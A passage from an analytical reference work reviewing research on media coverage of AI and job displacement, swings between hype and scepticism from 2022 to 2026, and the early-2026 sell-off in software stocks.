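*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examines AI coverage in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal. Although published in 2026, the study covers July 2021 to June 2022, ending five months before ChatGPT appeared. Three trained graduate students coded 208 articles that had AI as a central topic.

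Benefits outweighed drawbacks in 46 per cent of the articles, and the reverse was true in 37 per cent. The most common drawback, in 53 per cent of articles, was that AI had shortcomings. Fear of massive job losses appeared in only five of the 208 articles. Some even presented AI's slow progress as a good thing because it preserved jobs.

Vicsek and colleagues also looked for hype, which they define as grandiose positive expectations, a narrower definition than the one in this reference. Most articles contained none. When hype appeared, it often took up a sentence or two and came from people in the industry. Articles more often described AI as falling short of its promises, and sometimes did so throughout, as in a New York Times piece on the decline of IBM's Watson. Nine in ten articles focused on the present.

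Someone reading these three papers in early 2022 would therefore have had little reason to expect AI to destroy many jobs. AI has improved so quickly since then that the papers seem to have understated its capabilities rather than exaggerated them.

### Who gets quoted

The same study found a large difference between articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion and articles that quoted no one with a stake. Those with a stake include university researchers working on the product as well as the companies selling it.

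| People quoted | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only people without a stake, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

The subject of an article may determine both its tone and which sources the reporter uses. A reporter covering a product launch will naturally call the company, while one investigating a biased algorithm will call its critics. The figures therefore don't show that developers persuade journalists to write favourable articles.

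Reporters sometimes countered their sources by adding criticism of their own. As a result, drawbacks outweighed benefits in 38 per cent of the New York Times articles that quoted only people with a stake, and in 7 per cent of such articles in The Wall Street Journal. Activists were the most critical sources, but only eight articles quoted any, while 155 quoted someone from a business.

These results complicate the theory that AI companies use the press to spread alarm. In 2021 and 2022, articles that featured only developers' views were mostly positive. However, the coding can't distinguish positive articles that imply job losses from those that don't. If a vendor boasted that its product could replace ten clerks, a coder would probably record that as a benefit. The sample also predates chief executives' predictions of mass unemployment in interviews, so the pattern may have changed.

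### The turn towards danger after ChatGPT

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compares news coverage from the six months before ChatGPT's launch with coverage from the six months after it. It uses 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News, the Daily Mail and The Times of India. The abstract describes a tenfold rise in media attention, but the monthly average in the data rose slightly more than sixfold, from 132 articles to 842. Even that may be too high, because the researchers found the articles through Google, which seems to favour recent pages.

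The researchers measured talk of danger with software that labels the kind of situation a sentence describes, such as a warning, a crime or something at risk. The share of articles with at least one such label rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent. That rise was modest, but the total number of articles about AI also increased hugely. Multiplying the shares by the monthly averages gives about 50 articles a month with some talk of danger before the launch and about 377 after it. If the share had not risen, there would still have been about 317, so most of the increase came from the growth in AI coverage overall.

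After the launch, the articles also presented AI as the source of danger more often. Two annotators separately read 400 sentences containing danger language. They judged AI to be the source in about a third of the sentences from before the launch and about two-thirds of those from after it. In the others, AI played no clear part or helped to prevent harm. Ryazanov and colleagues attribute the change mainly to stories about fraud and abuse, including cheating in exams, and to vague threats with no stated victim. They do not name job losses among the main causes.

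Words for warning became three times as common relative to other language. Ryazanov and colleagues read this as a shift towards caution and perhaps alarmism, but word counts can't distinguish an accurate report of an expert's warning from an invented scare. Experts and political leaders also appeared more often in coverage after the launch, so some of the new alarm may have come from the people journalists quoted.

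A longer study of American coverage found a smaller change. For a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)*, Paluch (2026) analysed 14,752 articles from 14 outlets, excluding opinion pieces. The articles' emotional tone became slightly more negative over the seven years, while their language about the future became more positive. Paluch found no reliable overall drop in tone between the month before ChatGPT's launch and the month after. His search required the exact phrase "artificial intelligence", so it could have missed articles that mentioned only ChatGPT.

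The largest count comes from the European Commission and the European Parliament's research service. Reitis-Munstermann, Kotseva and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gathered 293,729 articles published by mainstream media worldwide between January 2022 and July 2025. A machine-learning model classed fewer than 30 per cent as negative, and positive articles were the largest group throughout. This doesn't contradict the 44.8 per cent from the free news sites, because a positive article can still mention risk.

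But the positive majority is weaker evidence about AI than it seems, because the model recorded whether the news was good or bad, and much of it was ordinary business news. Many of the positive headlines were about start-ups that had raised money or won awards, and many of the negative ones were about start-ups that had gone bankrupt or couldn't find investors.

Reitis-Munstermann and colleagues associate alarm about job losses with a separate group of 4,813 articles from "unverified sources", which fact-checkers or the EU's diplomatic service had flagged as possible spreaders of false information. One of these sources claimed that generative AI could displace millions of jobs. This division is too sharp, because the examples from the unverified group include an article in The Nation, a long-established American magazine, and mainstream articles also discussed job displacement. Amodei's forecast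 about half of entry-level office jobs, which Axios published during the study period, was at least as alarming as a claim about millions of jobs worldwide.

### Why North American coverage is gloomier

In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) compared 12 English-language newspapers from North America, China, India and the Middle East. They collected 8,924 articles about AI published from January 2022 to September 2024. For comparison, they added 4,000 articles that their search had found but that were mainly about something else. Two AI models then stated the moral of each article in a sentence and reduced it to a few keywords. Words such as "risk", "privacy" and "accountability" counted as cautionary, and words such as "progress" and "opportunity" as innovative.

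North American papers were the most cautionary. The morals they drew stressed scepticism, exploitation and greed more than those in other papers, and prosperity and cooperation less. They were negative in 33.1 per cent of their AI articles, against 12.8 to 14.7 per cent elsewhere. But they were also negative in 40.8 per cent of their comparison articles, so North American journalists may write gloomily about most things, including AI.

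To test this, Piper and Pearman asked how much more often North American papers drew a cautionary moral than other papers did in articles with the same tone. Suppose, for illustration, that in every country 80 per cent of negative articles and 30 per cent of other articles carry a cautionary moral. If 40 per cent of one country's articles are negative, half of all its articles will carry such a moral (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3). If only 10 per cent of another country's articles are negative, the figure will be 35 per cent. The countries differ by 15 points, even though their journalists draw the same lessons from the same kind of story. Comparing only articles with the same tone removes this gap.

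In the real data, this adjustment reduced the gap from 15.1 to 5.0 percentage points. About two-thirds of North America's extra caution was associated with its more negative tone. Dropping any one newspaper left the adjusted gap between 3.9 and 6.3 points, so no single paper accounts for it.

The finding that these North American papers are gloomier about AI is convincing, but the explanation is weaker because of how the study measured tone. According to the published instructions, the AI models assessed how each story represented AI, not how negative the story was in general. An article that represents AI negatively will usually carry a cautionary moral about AI, so adjusting for tone may have removed some of the concern the study meant to isolate. The comparison articles also came from a search for AI, so they are a poor substitute for North American news as a whole.

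A regional difference also doesn't show which papers are exaggerating. North American papers may be too gloomy about AI, or papers elsewhere may not be critical enough of technologies that their governments want to promote. One of the two papers representing China, China Daily, is state-owned.

The regional differences also depend on which harm researchers count. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) examined only articles that reported a negative effect of AI, using 12,385 from six countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. Social, economic and environmental harms, a category that includes effects on work, appeared in 44.6 per cent of the South African articles, 37.3 per cent of the American, 28.9 per cent of the Indian and 25.1 per cent of the Israeli. Coverage of these harms did not rise or fall steadily from left to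 right in the United States, where right-leaning outlets reported them least, at 25.7 per cent, and centre-right outlets most, at 40.2 per cent.

These figures give a rough upper limit on the share of stories about job losses. Allaham and colleagues found a negative effect in about 40 per cent of the 31,252 articles they could download. If American articles resembled the rest, about 15 per cent of them reported a social, economic or environmental harm (0.4 × 0.373). Stories about lost jobs were only part of that 15 per cent, which also included stories about inequality, culture and pollution.

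Coverage also differs by language. In *Reframing Datafication*, Paganoni and Becerra (2026) compared 836 English-language articles on AI and big data with 826 in Spanish, most of them from Latin America and Spain, up to July 2024. Automation, job displacement and labour conflicts were more prominent in the Spanish articles, while investment and competition between companies dominated the English ones. Many of the largest technology companies are American, so an English-language reporter may cover AI as local business news, while a reporter in Buenos Aires may cover it as a foreign technology that affects local workers.

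### AI as something that simply happens

An article can exaggerate a threat by treating an uncertain outcome as settled, even if its tone isn't gloomy. João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied The New York Times, the Dutch paper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found that all three papers presented AI's impact as unavoidable, though its course was still uncertain, but they did not find systematic hype. Magalhães thinks this presentation served large technology companies' interests, and that journalists should have given more space to people who want to resist how those companies develop and release AI.

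When the press reports claims that AI will replace workers, making the outcome seem inevitable is a more serious fault than a dark tone. It encourages readers to overlook the steps between what AI can do and what happens to a job.

A sentence such as "AI is taking jobs" can have the same effect, because it leaves out the employer. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* (Nguyen and Wischnewski, 2026) analysed 18,032 articles published from 2022 to 2024 by 15 outlets in Europe, Asia, North America and the Middle East. Of the 1,631 that focused on large language models, 45.5 per cent presented the technology as an agent that does things by itself, but only 8.8 per cent described it as thinking or understanding. Only about 6 per cent of the sentences with a language model as their subject explicitly said that it could not do something of this kind.

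Nguyen and Wischnewski warn against treating all such language as hype. It can repeat a company's publicity, but it can also be a convenient way to explain software, or an insult, as when a journalist calls chatbots "bullshitters". They also found that business and technology was the dominant theme everywhere. After that, European and North American outlets put more stress on risk and ethics, and Asian outlets on education, industry and practical uses.

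Lee and Park (2026), in *Framing Generative AI*, found that The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal discussed generative AI's social and economic effects more than its cultural or political ones. When the two papers said who had caused an ethical problem or should solve it, they pointed to society more often than to individuals. That may be fair for a problem such as misinformation, but in coverage of layoffs it could hide the fact that a particular manager decided to make them, possibly for reasons other than AI.

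Exaggeration can also make the technology look better than it is. Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues reviewed 30 studies of AI coverage and found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing" in most, according to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. Graves-Sandriman found that British news described both big data and generative AI as revolutionary, which suggests that journalists apply the word rather freely to new technologies. In *AI Hype in Journalism*, Dodds, Mine and colleagues (2026) attribute hype to the norms of journalism, the workings of digital media and promises from the technology elite. If they are right, even careful reporters can collectively produce hype, because each has to explain why a development is new and important.

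### Few studies count stories about lost jobs

The content analyses find fairly consistently that news coverage of AI is mixed, is more often positive than negative in most samples, and has discussed danger more since ChatGPT. They provide much weaker evidence on displacement claims, because few of them count such claims separately.

| Study | Period | Closest measure of alarm about jobs |
| --- | --- | --- |
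| Vicsek and colleagues | July 2021 – June 2022 | Articles that mention massive job losses |
| Ryazanov and colleagues | May 2022 – May 2023 | Danger language of every kind |
| Allaham and colleagues | January 2022 – October 2024 | Social, economic and environmental harms together |
| Paganoni and Becerra | October 2019 – July 2024 | Prominence of education and labour as topics |
| Piper and Pearman | January 2022 – September 2024 | Cautionary morals |
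| Reitis-Munstermann and colleagues | January 2022 – July 2025 | Tone, with job displacement as one theme among many |

The dates of the studies are just as serious a limitation. Only the European count runs as late as Amodei's May 2025 forecast, and none runs as late as Shumer's essay or the headlines about the legal plugin in February 2026. The monthly number of mainstream articles in the European count had nearly halved from its earlier level by March 2025. Coverage in 2026 may not resemble coverage in 2023, when exam cheating was news and AI could do much less paid work.

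*Artificial Intelligence in 2024*, an analysis of established American media, found that job displacement was a recurring fear, along with disinformation, biased algorithms, environmental harm and human extinction. It does not show that jobs dominated the coverage.

Readers who feel they see constant warnings about AI and jobs can be right, even if a content analysis finds such warnings rare. Suppose news outlets publish 10,000 articles about generative AI in a month, slightly fewer than the European count found in June 2023, and only 2 per cent of them predict mass job losses. That is still 200 articles, or six or seven a day. People worried about their work will notice and share those articles and ignore other AI news, such as a start-up winning a prize, so they would see a job-loss prediction every morning.

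*AI & Jobs* (2026), by the American advocacy group TechEquity, examined 28 of the publications that news and opinion articles on AI and work cite most. Thirteen concluded that AI was causing, or would cause, significant job displacement. TechEquity argues that the direst predictions get the most attention, but slightly more than half of the publications did not reach that conclusion, so journalists did not simply ignore reassuring research. To show bias, we would need to know how often journalists cited each publication and what share of all research on the subject predicts large job losses.

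Comparisons between kinds of outlet are also scarce. Before ChatGPT, the Wall Street Journal was more positive than the two general newspapers, which fits the suspicion that the business press stresses AI's savings while the general press stresses its drawbacks. Kessler, Ponniah and colleagues (2025) designed a direct test in *Thirteen Ways of Looking at an Algorithm*, using 3,770 articles from the year after ChatGPT's launch. They planned to compare national news with trade publications such as Variety, and to code separately for articles that present AI as a way to cut costs and those that present it as a cause of job losses and lower wages. They expected trade publications for executives to favour ownership and productivity over the interests of creative workers, but in October 2025 they were still coding and had no results. None of these studies examines newsletters separately, although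 Shumer's essay and much other writing predicting the demise of software companies reached readers outside newspapers.

The other gap in this research concerns headlines. Mike Perkins and Jasper Roe studied 671 British headlines from early 2023 and found both promises of solutions and warnings of imminent danger, but they did not read the articles. Studies that code whole articles can miss a frightening headline above a balanced report. Many people see only the headline, so an average over the full text may understate how alarming the news seems to them.

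A better test would follow a single claim from its source into the news. Amodei's 2025 forecast would be a good choice because it used the word "could", applied only to entry-level office jobs and gave a range of dates. Researchers could collect every article that repeated the forecast and count how many headlines kept all three qualifications. This would show whether most headlines exaggerated the forecast, for instance by stating that AI will take half of all jobs, or repeated it accurately, in which case any exaggeration was Amodei's.

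## Why tech discussion swings between hype and scepticism

Much of the argument over claims that AI will displace products and jobs takes place outside newspapers, on X (formerly Twitter), Reddit (a site made up of thousands of forums) and Hacker News (where programmers share links and comment on them). Opinion on these sites and among technology investors has swung repeatedly between hype and scepticism since 2022, sometimes within weeks. Figures from the same dates suggest that these swings were only partly a response to changes in the technology.

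### A chronology, 2022 to 2026

Two measures, annualised revenue and the time horizon, cover most of the period. Annualised revenue is usually a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve. The time horizon comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* defines it as the time a human expert would need for a task that a model completes half the time. Most of METR's tasks involve software.

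- November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT, to widespread amazement. GPT-3.5, the model behind it, had a time horizon of 36 seconds, according to METR figures collected in *AI Doubling Rate*. Voronoi puts OpenAI's revenue in early 2023 at $200 million a year.
- Mid-2023: Visits to ChatGPT's website fell in June for the first time, and commentators asked whether the novelty had worn off. By late in the year there were fewer headlines, as the World Economic Forum's *Life after the hype* noted. OpenAI nevertheless ended 2023 with revenue of $2 billion, according to the research group Epoch AI (2025).
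- Summer 2024: Investors argued over whether AI could ever repay what companies were spending on it. During a fall in technology shares, Goldman (2024), in *Generative AI is getting kicked off its pedestal*, predicted a painful but healthy correction. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled that year, from $2.1 billion to $6.5 billion, by the count of Epoch AI (2026).
- November 2024: News reports that OpenAI's next large model had improved less than hoped made "scaling has hit a wall" a popular claim. Scaling means training larger models on more data. In December OpenAI released o1, with a time horizon of about 40 minutes.
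- January 2025: The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which rivalled OpenAI's best public models at a much lower reported cost, and shares in Nvidia fell by 17 per cent in a day. Over the next seven months OpenAI's revenue rose from $5 billion to $13 billion and Anthropic's from $1 billion to $5 billion, according to Epoch AI (2025).
- August 2025: GPT-5 disappointed many users, and a report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) declared that 95 per cent of organisations were getting nothing from generative AI. METR measured GPT-5's time horizon at more than two hours.
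- February 2026: Software shares fell and Shumer's essay spread. Anthropic's new Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 14 and a half hours, and by March the two companies' revenue had reached $44 billion, according to AlgeriaTech's *Two Companies, $44 Billion, and the Future of Enterprise AI*.
- September 2026: The Economist announced that the jobs apocalypse was "postponed", as Slashdot's *The Jobs Apocalypse Is Postponed. An AI Jobs Boom Is Here* (2026) reported. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had reached $105 billion in August.
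- November and December 2026: Amodei's warning of an employment crisis within five years was back in the headlines, two weeks after Kapoor and colleagues had argued that institutions would set the pace of change. AI models had reached 94 per cent on the FrontierMath test by September.

Revenue grew at an increasing rate through all these swings in opinion. According to Epoch AI, it grew 3.1-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 7.5-fold in the first part of 2026. Falling demand therefore can't explain the gloomy periods. But rising sales don't settle the 2024 dispute, because those sceptics doubted that revenue would ever exceed costs.

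The capability figures give the doubters more support. GPT-4 had a time horizon of 5.4 minutes in March 2023, and an updated version reached only 6.6 minutes in April 2024. By this measure, people who complained that spring that AI had stopped improving were roughly right. Complaints peaked in November, a few weeks before o1 reached 40 minutes. Those who said scaling had hit a wall may still have been right about one method, since much of o1's improvement came from reasoning for longer before it answered.

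METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks by a third in January 2026, so the last time horizon is only roughly comparable with the earlier ones. But this change is far too small to explain the rise from minutes to hours.

### The report that 95 per cent of organisations got no return

*The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report from MIT's NANDA project on networks of AI agents, gave sceptics their most quoted statistic. It states that companies had invested $30–40 billion in generative AI and that "95% of organizations are getting zero return".

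The sample was small and far from random. According to PPC Land, the researchers looked at more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people from 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences. If the successful 5 per cent refers to the 52 organisations, that is about three of them. Even in a random sample, three successes out of 52 would be compatible with a true rate of about 1 to 16 per cent.

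The 95 per cent figure also covers only AI tools that a company builds or buys for a particular task. General chatbots did much better.

| | Tools for a particular task | General chatbots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Organisations that looked into them | 60% | Over 80%, including pilots |
| Organisations that ran a pilot | 20% | Not given separately |
| Organisations that put them into use | 5% | Nearly 40% |
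| Share of pilots that led to use | 25% (5 ÷ 20) | About 83% |

The headline failure rate includes the four-fifths of organisations that never piloted a task-specific tool. Of those that did, a quarter put the tool into use. MIT NANDA added to the confusion by describing the 5 per cent variously as a share of organisations, pilots and tools.

The researchers counted a task-specific tool as a success if users or executives had "remarked" that it had a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit, and did not check the companies' accounts. A tool that saved money would therefore count as a failure if nobody mentioned it, and a failed tool could count as a success if an executive exaggerated its results. This makes "zero return" much too strong. MIT NANDA did warn that its figures were only "directionally accurate" and that organisations might define success differently, but readers could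 easily miss those warnings next to the headline number.

Press reports changed the claim again. On 18 August 2025, Estrada (2025) wrote in Fortune's newsletter for finance chiefs that about 5 per cent of pilots achieve "rapid revenue acceleration". By that standard, a tool that halved a company's legal costs would fail. The next day, Fortune (2025) published a second article on the same report, about a "shadow AI economy". Workers at more than 90 per cent of the companies regularly used personal chatbot accounts for their jobs, while only 40 per cent of the companies had bought an official subscription. One worker is enough for a company to count towards the 90 per cent, so that figure is weak evidence too. Still, readers who saw only one of the articles would have thought either that companies were giving up on AI or that their staff couldn't do without it, depending on which one they read.

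The report also recommends AI agents that remember and learn, which is close to what NANDA works on. The underlying finding still has some value. Many companies evaluated specialised AI tools in 2025, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption would predict that few got them working in daily use, as happened. The low rate of daily use was weak evidence that AI could not do the work.

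### The Gartner hype cycle

People in technology often explain swings between hype and scepticism with the hype cycle, a curve that the research firm Gartner has published since 1995. It has five stages: a breakthrough, a "peak of inflated expectations", a "trough of disillusionment", a "slope of enlightenment" and a "plateau of productivity". Gartner tells clients that the curve shows how a technology will evolve and helps them decide whether to invest early or wait. BigDATAwire's *GenAI Begins Journey Into Trough of Disillusionment* (2024) reported that Gartner placed generative AI just past the peak in August 2024.

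Gartner's hype cycle curve summarises its analysts' judgement. Lee Rainie, who directed technology research at the Pew Research Center, said it was "not specifically based on data" but often agreed with other well-informed observers. This is a reasonable defence of the curve as a record of informed opinion at a given moment, but it doesn't show that technologies usually follow the whole path.

Researchers who checked found that most technologies do not follow Gartner's hype cycle. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, searched Gartner's records for the pattern and found inconsistencies. Van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013), in *Comparing technological hype cycles*, compared internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors, and concluded that patterns of hype "vary a lot". According to *Worth Reading* (2020), the investor Michael Mullany went through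 Gartner's charts and found that many technologies die out, while some major ones become mainstream with hardly anyone noticing.

The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) extended Mullany's work and estimated that perhaps a fifth of technologies go through the full sequence of excitement, despondency and widespread use. It also estimated that six in ten of those that fall into the trough do not recover, which implies that only about half of technologies fall into it (0.2 ÷ 0.4). Cloud computing and solar power rose without a bust, whereas home 3D printers never recovered from theirs. The numbers are rough because classifying the mood around a technology is partly guesswork, but they suggest that technologies do not all follow this sequence.

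Noah Smith had predicted that AI would be like every other technology, with an expensive build-out, "a huge bust" and then a slow revival. The Economist replied in the same article that recovery was far from certain and that "easy come, easy go" was a better guide to AI's future. Over the next two years AI companies' sales rose rather than collapsing, growing 16-fold between the start of 2025 and August 2026. Smith's bust could still come, since railways and the internet both had customers when their investors lost money. The Economist's rule of thumb looks worse, because generative AI caught on easily and is still in use.

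The hype cycle also has only one peak and one trough, while opinion about AI has risen and fallen several times since 2022. Someone who applies the curve loosely can fit it to almost anything. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) tracked the tone of tweets about generative AI for the 100 days after ChatGPT's launch. It found an early high, a drop and a partial recovery, and interpreted them as the stages of Gartner's cycle. On that interpretation, people had passed through disillusionment by March 2023, seventeen months before Gartner said they were entering it.

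### How promises produce disappointment

The sociology of expectations explains the swings without a fixed curve. Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and Harro van Lente set out the field's main ideas in a 2006 article, *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology*. They argue that promises about a technology help to shape what happens, because people act on them. The process runs roughly like this:

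1. Developers need money and staff before they have a finished product, so they describe what it will do.
2. Investors, governments and rivals act on the promise. Once enough of them do, staying out begins to look risky.
3. The promise becomes the standard by which people judge the results.
4. When the results fall short, people stop trusting those who made the promise, and may also lose interest in the useful work that it paid for.

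On this account, people can become disappointed in something that is improving. Suppose an AI model can do 10 per cent of a job, and its maker promises 20 per cent by next year. If the next model can do 15 per cent, people will feel let down even though it can do 50 per cent more than the old one.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that using GPT-5 was like talking to a PhD-level expert in any subject. METR found that it could complete longer tasks than any model it had measured before, but many users judged it against Altman's description or the older model they were used to. Heavy investment also raises expectations. AI companies had raised nearly $100 billion by August 2025, by Epoch AI's count, so revenue of $18 billion at the two leading firms could worry an investor even if it impressed a customer.

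The theory is hard to refute because almost any change of mood can be attributed to some promise. But it suggests that opinion should sour most when a company advertises something people can't yet use, and researchers can check that with Reddit data.

### What people on Reddit complained about

*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) analyses 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit forums about AI products, written between October 2022 and December 2025. It uses a language model to classify posts as positive, negative or neutral about the AI model they mentioned, and checks the classifier against 150 posts labelled by people. It then compares the posts before and after each new release.

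Companies have demonstrated AI features before users could fully use them. In May 2024, OpenAI gave a live demonstration of GPT-4o in which it chatted aloud, let people interrupt it and responded to video. Most of these features were missing or limited when users first got the model. People asked why they could not use what they had just watched, and the share of posts complaining of a gap between expectation and reality rose by 19.4 percentage points, the largest change of any theme in the study.

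Claude 4, released in May 2025, had the opposite reception. Anthropic made Claude Code, its programming tool, generally available at the same time, so people could start working with the new model immediately. Positive posts rose by 5.3 points and negative ones fell by 10.5, the best result of any release. The contrast fits what the sociology of expectations predicts, but the two releases differed in many other ways, and programmers may be easier to please than people who hoped for a talking companion.

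GPT-5 drew the worst reaction of OpenAI's releases, with negative posts up by 10.3 points. Many of these users were angry because OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o, which they relied on for writing and coding or had come to treat as a friend. A journalist would have been largely wrong to read their anger as scepticism or fading interest in AI, because it came from attachment to an existing model.

Opinion moved in different directions for different companies. The share of negative posts about OpenAI's models rose from 27 to 46 per cent between late 2022 and late 2025, while the share for Anthropic's fell from 49 to 27 per cent between late 2023 and late 2025. If people had been swinging between hope and doubt about AI in general, the two shares should have moved together. These figures measure feelings about products better than belief in displacement claims, because Reddit users are more technical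 than the public and a post about a broken feature reveals little about what its writer expects to happen to jobs.

### Do people change their minds, or do different people get heard?

A forum's average opinion can change because new people join, even if no existing member changes their mind. The sharpest shift in the Reddit study followed the release of DeepSeek's R1, when the share of negative posts rose by 16 points. But the number of posts about DeepSeek's models also rose, from 119 before the release to 2,253 after it. If the people who wrote the first 119 had kept posting at the same rate, they would have written only about one in twenty of the later posts. Most of the complaints probably came from newcomers who kept getting errors because DeepSeek's servers couldn't handle so many users.

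The best test follows the same people over time. *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (2023) compared users' tweets about AI in the 60 days before and after they first mentioned a generative AI tool. They tweeted about AI more often afterwards, but their tone generally did not change. Illustrators were one of a few exceptions. They had been more negative about AI than most other occupations, and at first they became more positive.

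The average tone of tweets tagged as being about AI did become more positive in early 2023. The researchers traced this largely to cryptocurrency promoters who had started adding the AI tag to their posts, rather than to growing enthusiasm for AI. After ChatGPT's launch, "memecoins" and "binance", the name of a cryptocurrency exchange, were among the words most typical of AI tweets. The test of whether individuals changed their minds covers only a few months around the launch, so it can't rule out slower changes.

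Opinion changed more slowly in forums for artists. *Examining the Prevalence and Dynamics of AI-Generated Media in Art Subreddits* (2024) looked at comments accusing a post of being AI-generated. In forums with no rule against AI images, the share of these comments that were negative rose from 28 per cent in early 2023 to 51 per cent at the end of the year. In forums that banned such images, it rose only from 39 to 42 per cent. The data don't show whether the same artists became more hostile or whether angrier ones started to comment.

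Public figures are easier to follow, and some have clearly changed what they say. By June 2026 several AI leaders had backed away from their forecasts of job losses. *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative* (Mousicos, 2026) describes Microsoft's AI chief as the latest to do so. In August the economist Erik Brynjolfsson said there was "still no sign of economy-wide job destruction". Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026) presents this as a change of mind, though Brynjolfsson still expected AI to affect entry-level jobs.

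Headlines can exaggerate a change of mind. In May 2026 The Economist ran a leading article headed "Prepare for an AI jobs apocalypse", and in September it called the apocalypse postponed. But in September it still allowed that AI might eventually make many people unemployable, which is consistent with its advice in May to prepare.

The argument over the "wall" in late 2024 included both kinds of change. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT. When the reports about OpenAI's next model appeared in November 2024, he said they confirmed his view. His opinion had not changed, but many more people were now willing to listen to it. Altman posted "there is no wall" on X in response to the wider discussion.

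François Chollet, an AI researcher who had long doubted that language models could handle unfamiliar problems, changed his assessment after OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024. His test, ARC-AGI, consists of visual puzzles that are easy for people but that AI models had mostly failed. GPT-4o scored about 5 per cent, while o3 scored up to 87.5 per cent, which Chollet called a "surprising and important" jump in ability. He had said in advance what would count as evidence, so it was easy to tell when he should change his mind.

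### Novelty, contrarians and uneven abilities

Novelty accounts for some of the swings. People post about a tool when they first try it and then lose interest, which would explain the drop in attention in mid-2023. Novelty explains less well why people became angry, and it can't explain why opinion of Anthropic's models improved for two years.

Another suggestion is that people get more attention online when they disagree with the crowd. A good attack on AI stands out when most posts are excited about it, as does optimism during a slump. This is plausible, and Marcus's larger audience in 2024 fits it, but the evidence is thin. *Social Media Reactions to Open Source Promotions* (2025) found that Hacker News comments on AI software projects were mostly neutral, more often positive than negative, and seldom heated. However, those comments were about free tools made by programmers, and such discussions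 may be friendlier than arguments about whether programmers will still have jobs. A proper test would compare how many readers the same writers get when they agree with the prevailing mood and when they oppose it.

AI's uneven abilities probably matter more, because they give both sides accurate evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of 14 and a half hours, meaning that it succeeds half the time on tasks that would take an expert that long. For an 80 per cent success rate, METR estimated a horizon of about one hour. An enthusiast can truthfully report that the model finished a job that would take an expert nearly two working days, while a manager who needs the work to be right four times out of five can reply that it is dependable only on jobs of an hour or so.

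One person's experience can support both hype and scepticism. MIT NANDA interviewed a corporate lawyer whose firm had spent $50,000 on a specialised contract-analysis tool. She preferred ChatGPT for first drafts because its output was better, but would not rely on it for important contracts because it forgot her clients' preferences and repeated its mistakes. One newsletter writer could cite her preference for ChatGPT as proof that a $20 subscription is destroying legal software, while another could cite her reservations as proof that AI isn't ready for legal work.

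Uneven abilities and early demonstrations are the explanations with the most evidence. They may also explain why better models have not ended the argument. Each new model does some things that sceptics had thought were years away, and its makers then promise more. Chollet praised o3 but added that it still failed at some very easy tasks.

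## What happened to the products AI was said to destroy

Each new AI model revives claims that AI will destroy established products, and sales and user numbers can be used to partly test them. Since 2022, people have most often made these claims about business software, Google Search, the homework service Chegg and the programmers' forum Stack Overflow. Between 2022 and 2025, Chegg lost half its revenue and Stack Overflow lost nearly all its new questions, while Google's search revenue grew by more than a third. Business software companies also kept growing, although investors cut their market value by about $1 trillion within two weeks in early 2026.

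### The "SaaSpocalypse"

Anthropic introduced Claude Cowork on 12 January 2026 and released the plugins on 30 January. Four days later the S&P software and services index, which tracks companies such as Microsoft, Oracle and Salesforce, fell by 4 per cent. Shareholders lost more than $285 billion that day, according to *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI*. Information Age put the loss since 28 January at around $1 trillion. Jeffrey Favuzza of the investment firm Jefferies called the sell-off the "SaaSpocalypse".

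On 20 February Anthropic announced a tool that finds security flaws in software, and shares in security companies fell. Four days later it announced plugins that connect Claude to products from Salesforce, Docusign and other companies, and software shares recovered some of their losses. The index reached its lowest point in April, more than 26 per cent below its late-January level, according to *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade* (Jose, 2026).

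One fear was that customers would use AI to write their own software instead of renting it. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had done this in 2025 when it replaced a website management system it rented from a company called Sanity. Cursor said it was saving tens of thousands of dollars. Sanity replied that its product also helped people work together, and that Cursor's replacement could not easily copy this.

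Another fear was that people would instruct an AI agent, which would then use the software for them. Salesforce, whose programs keep track of a company's customers and sales, would become "a passive database sitting in the background" (Henriques, 2026, *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't*).

Per-user pricing makes business software vulnerable even if no customer cancels. Suppose a company pays $100 a month for each of its 1,000 salespeople to have an account, or "seat", for a total of $1.2 million a year. If AI lets 600 people do the same work, the bill falls to $720,000, although the company relies on the software as much as before. To make up the difference, the seller would have to raise the monthly price to $167 a seat or charge for something else. Forrester, a research firm that has pronounced SaaS "as we know it" dead, expects contracts to move from charging per seat to charging for use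 or results. Customers would still be renting software under those contracts, though the change would be large for sellers.

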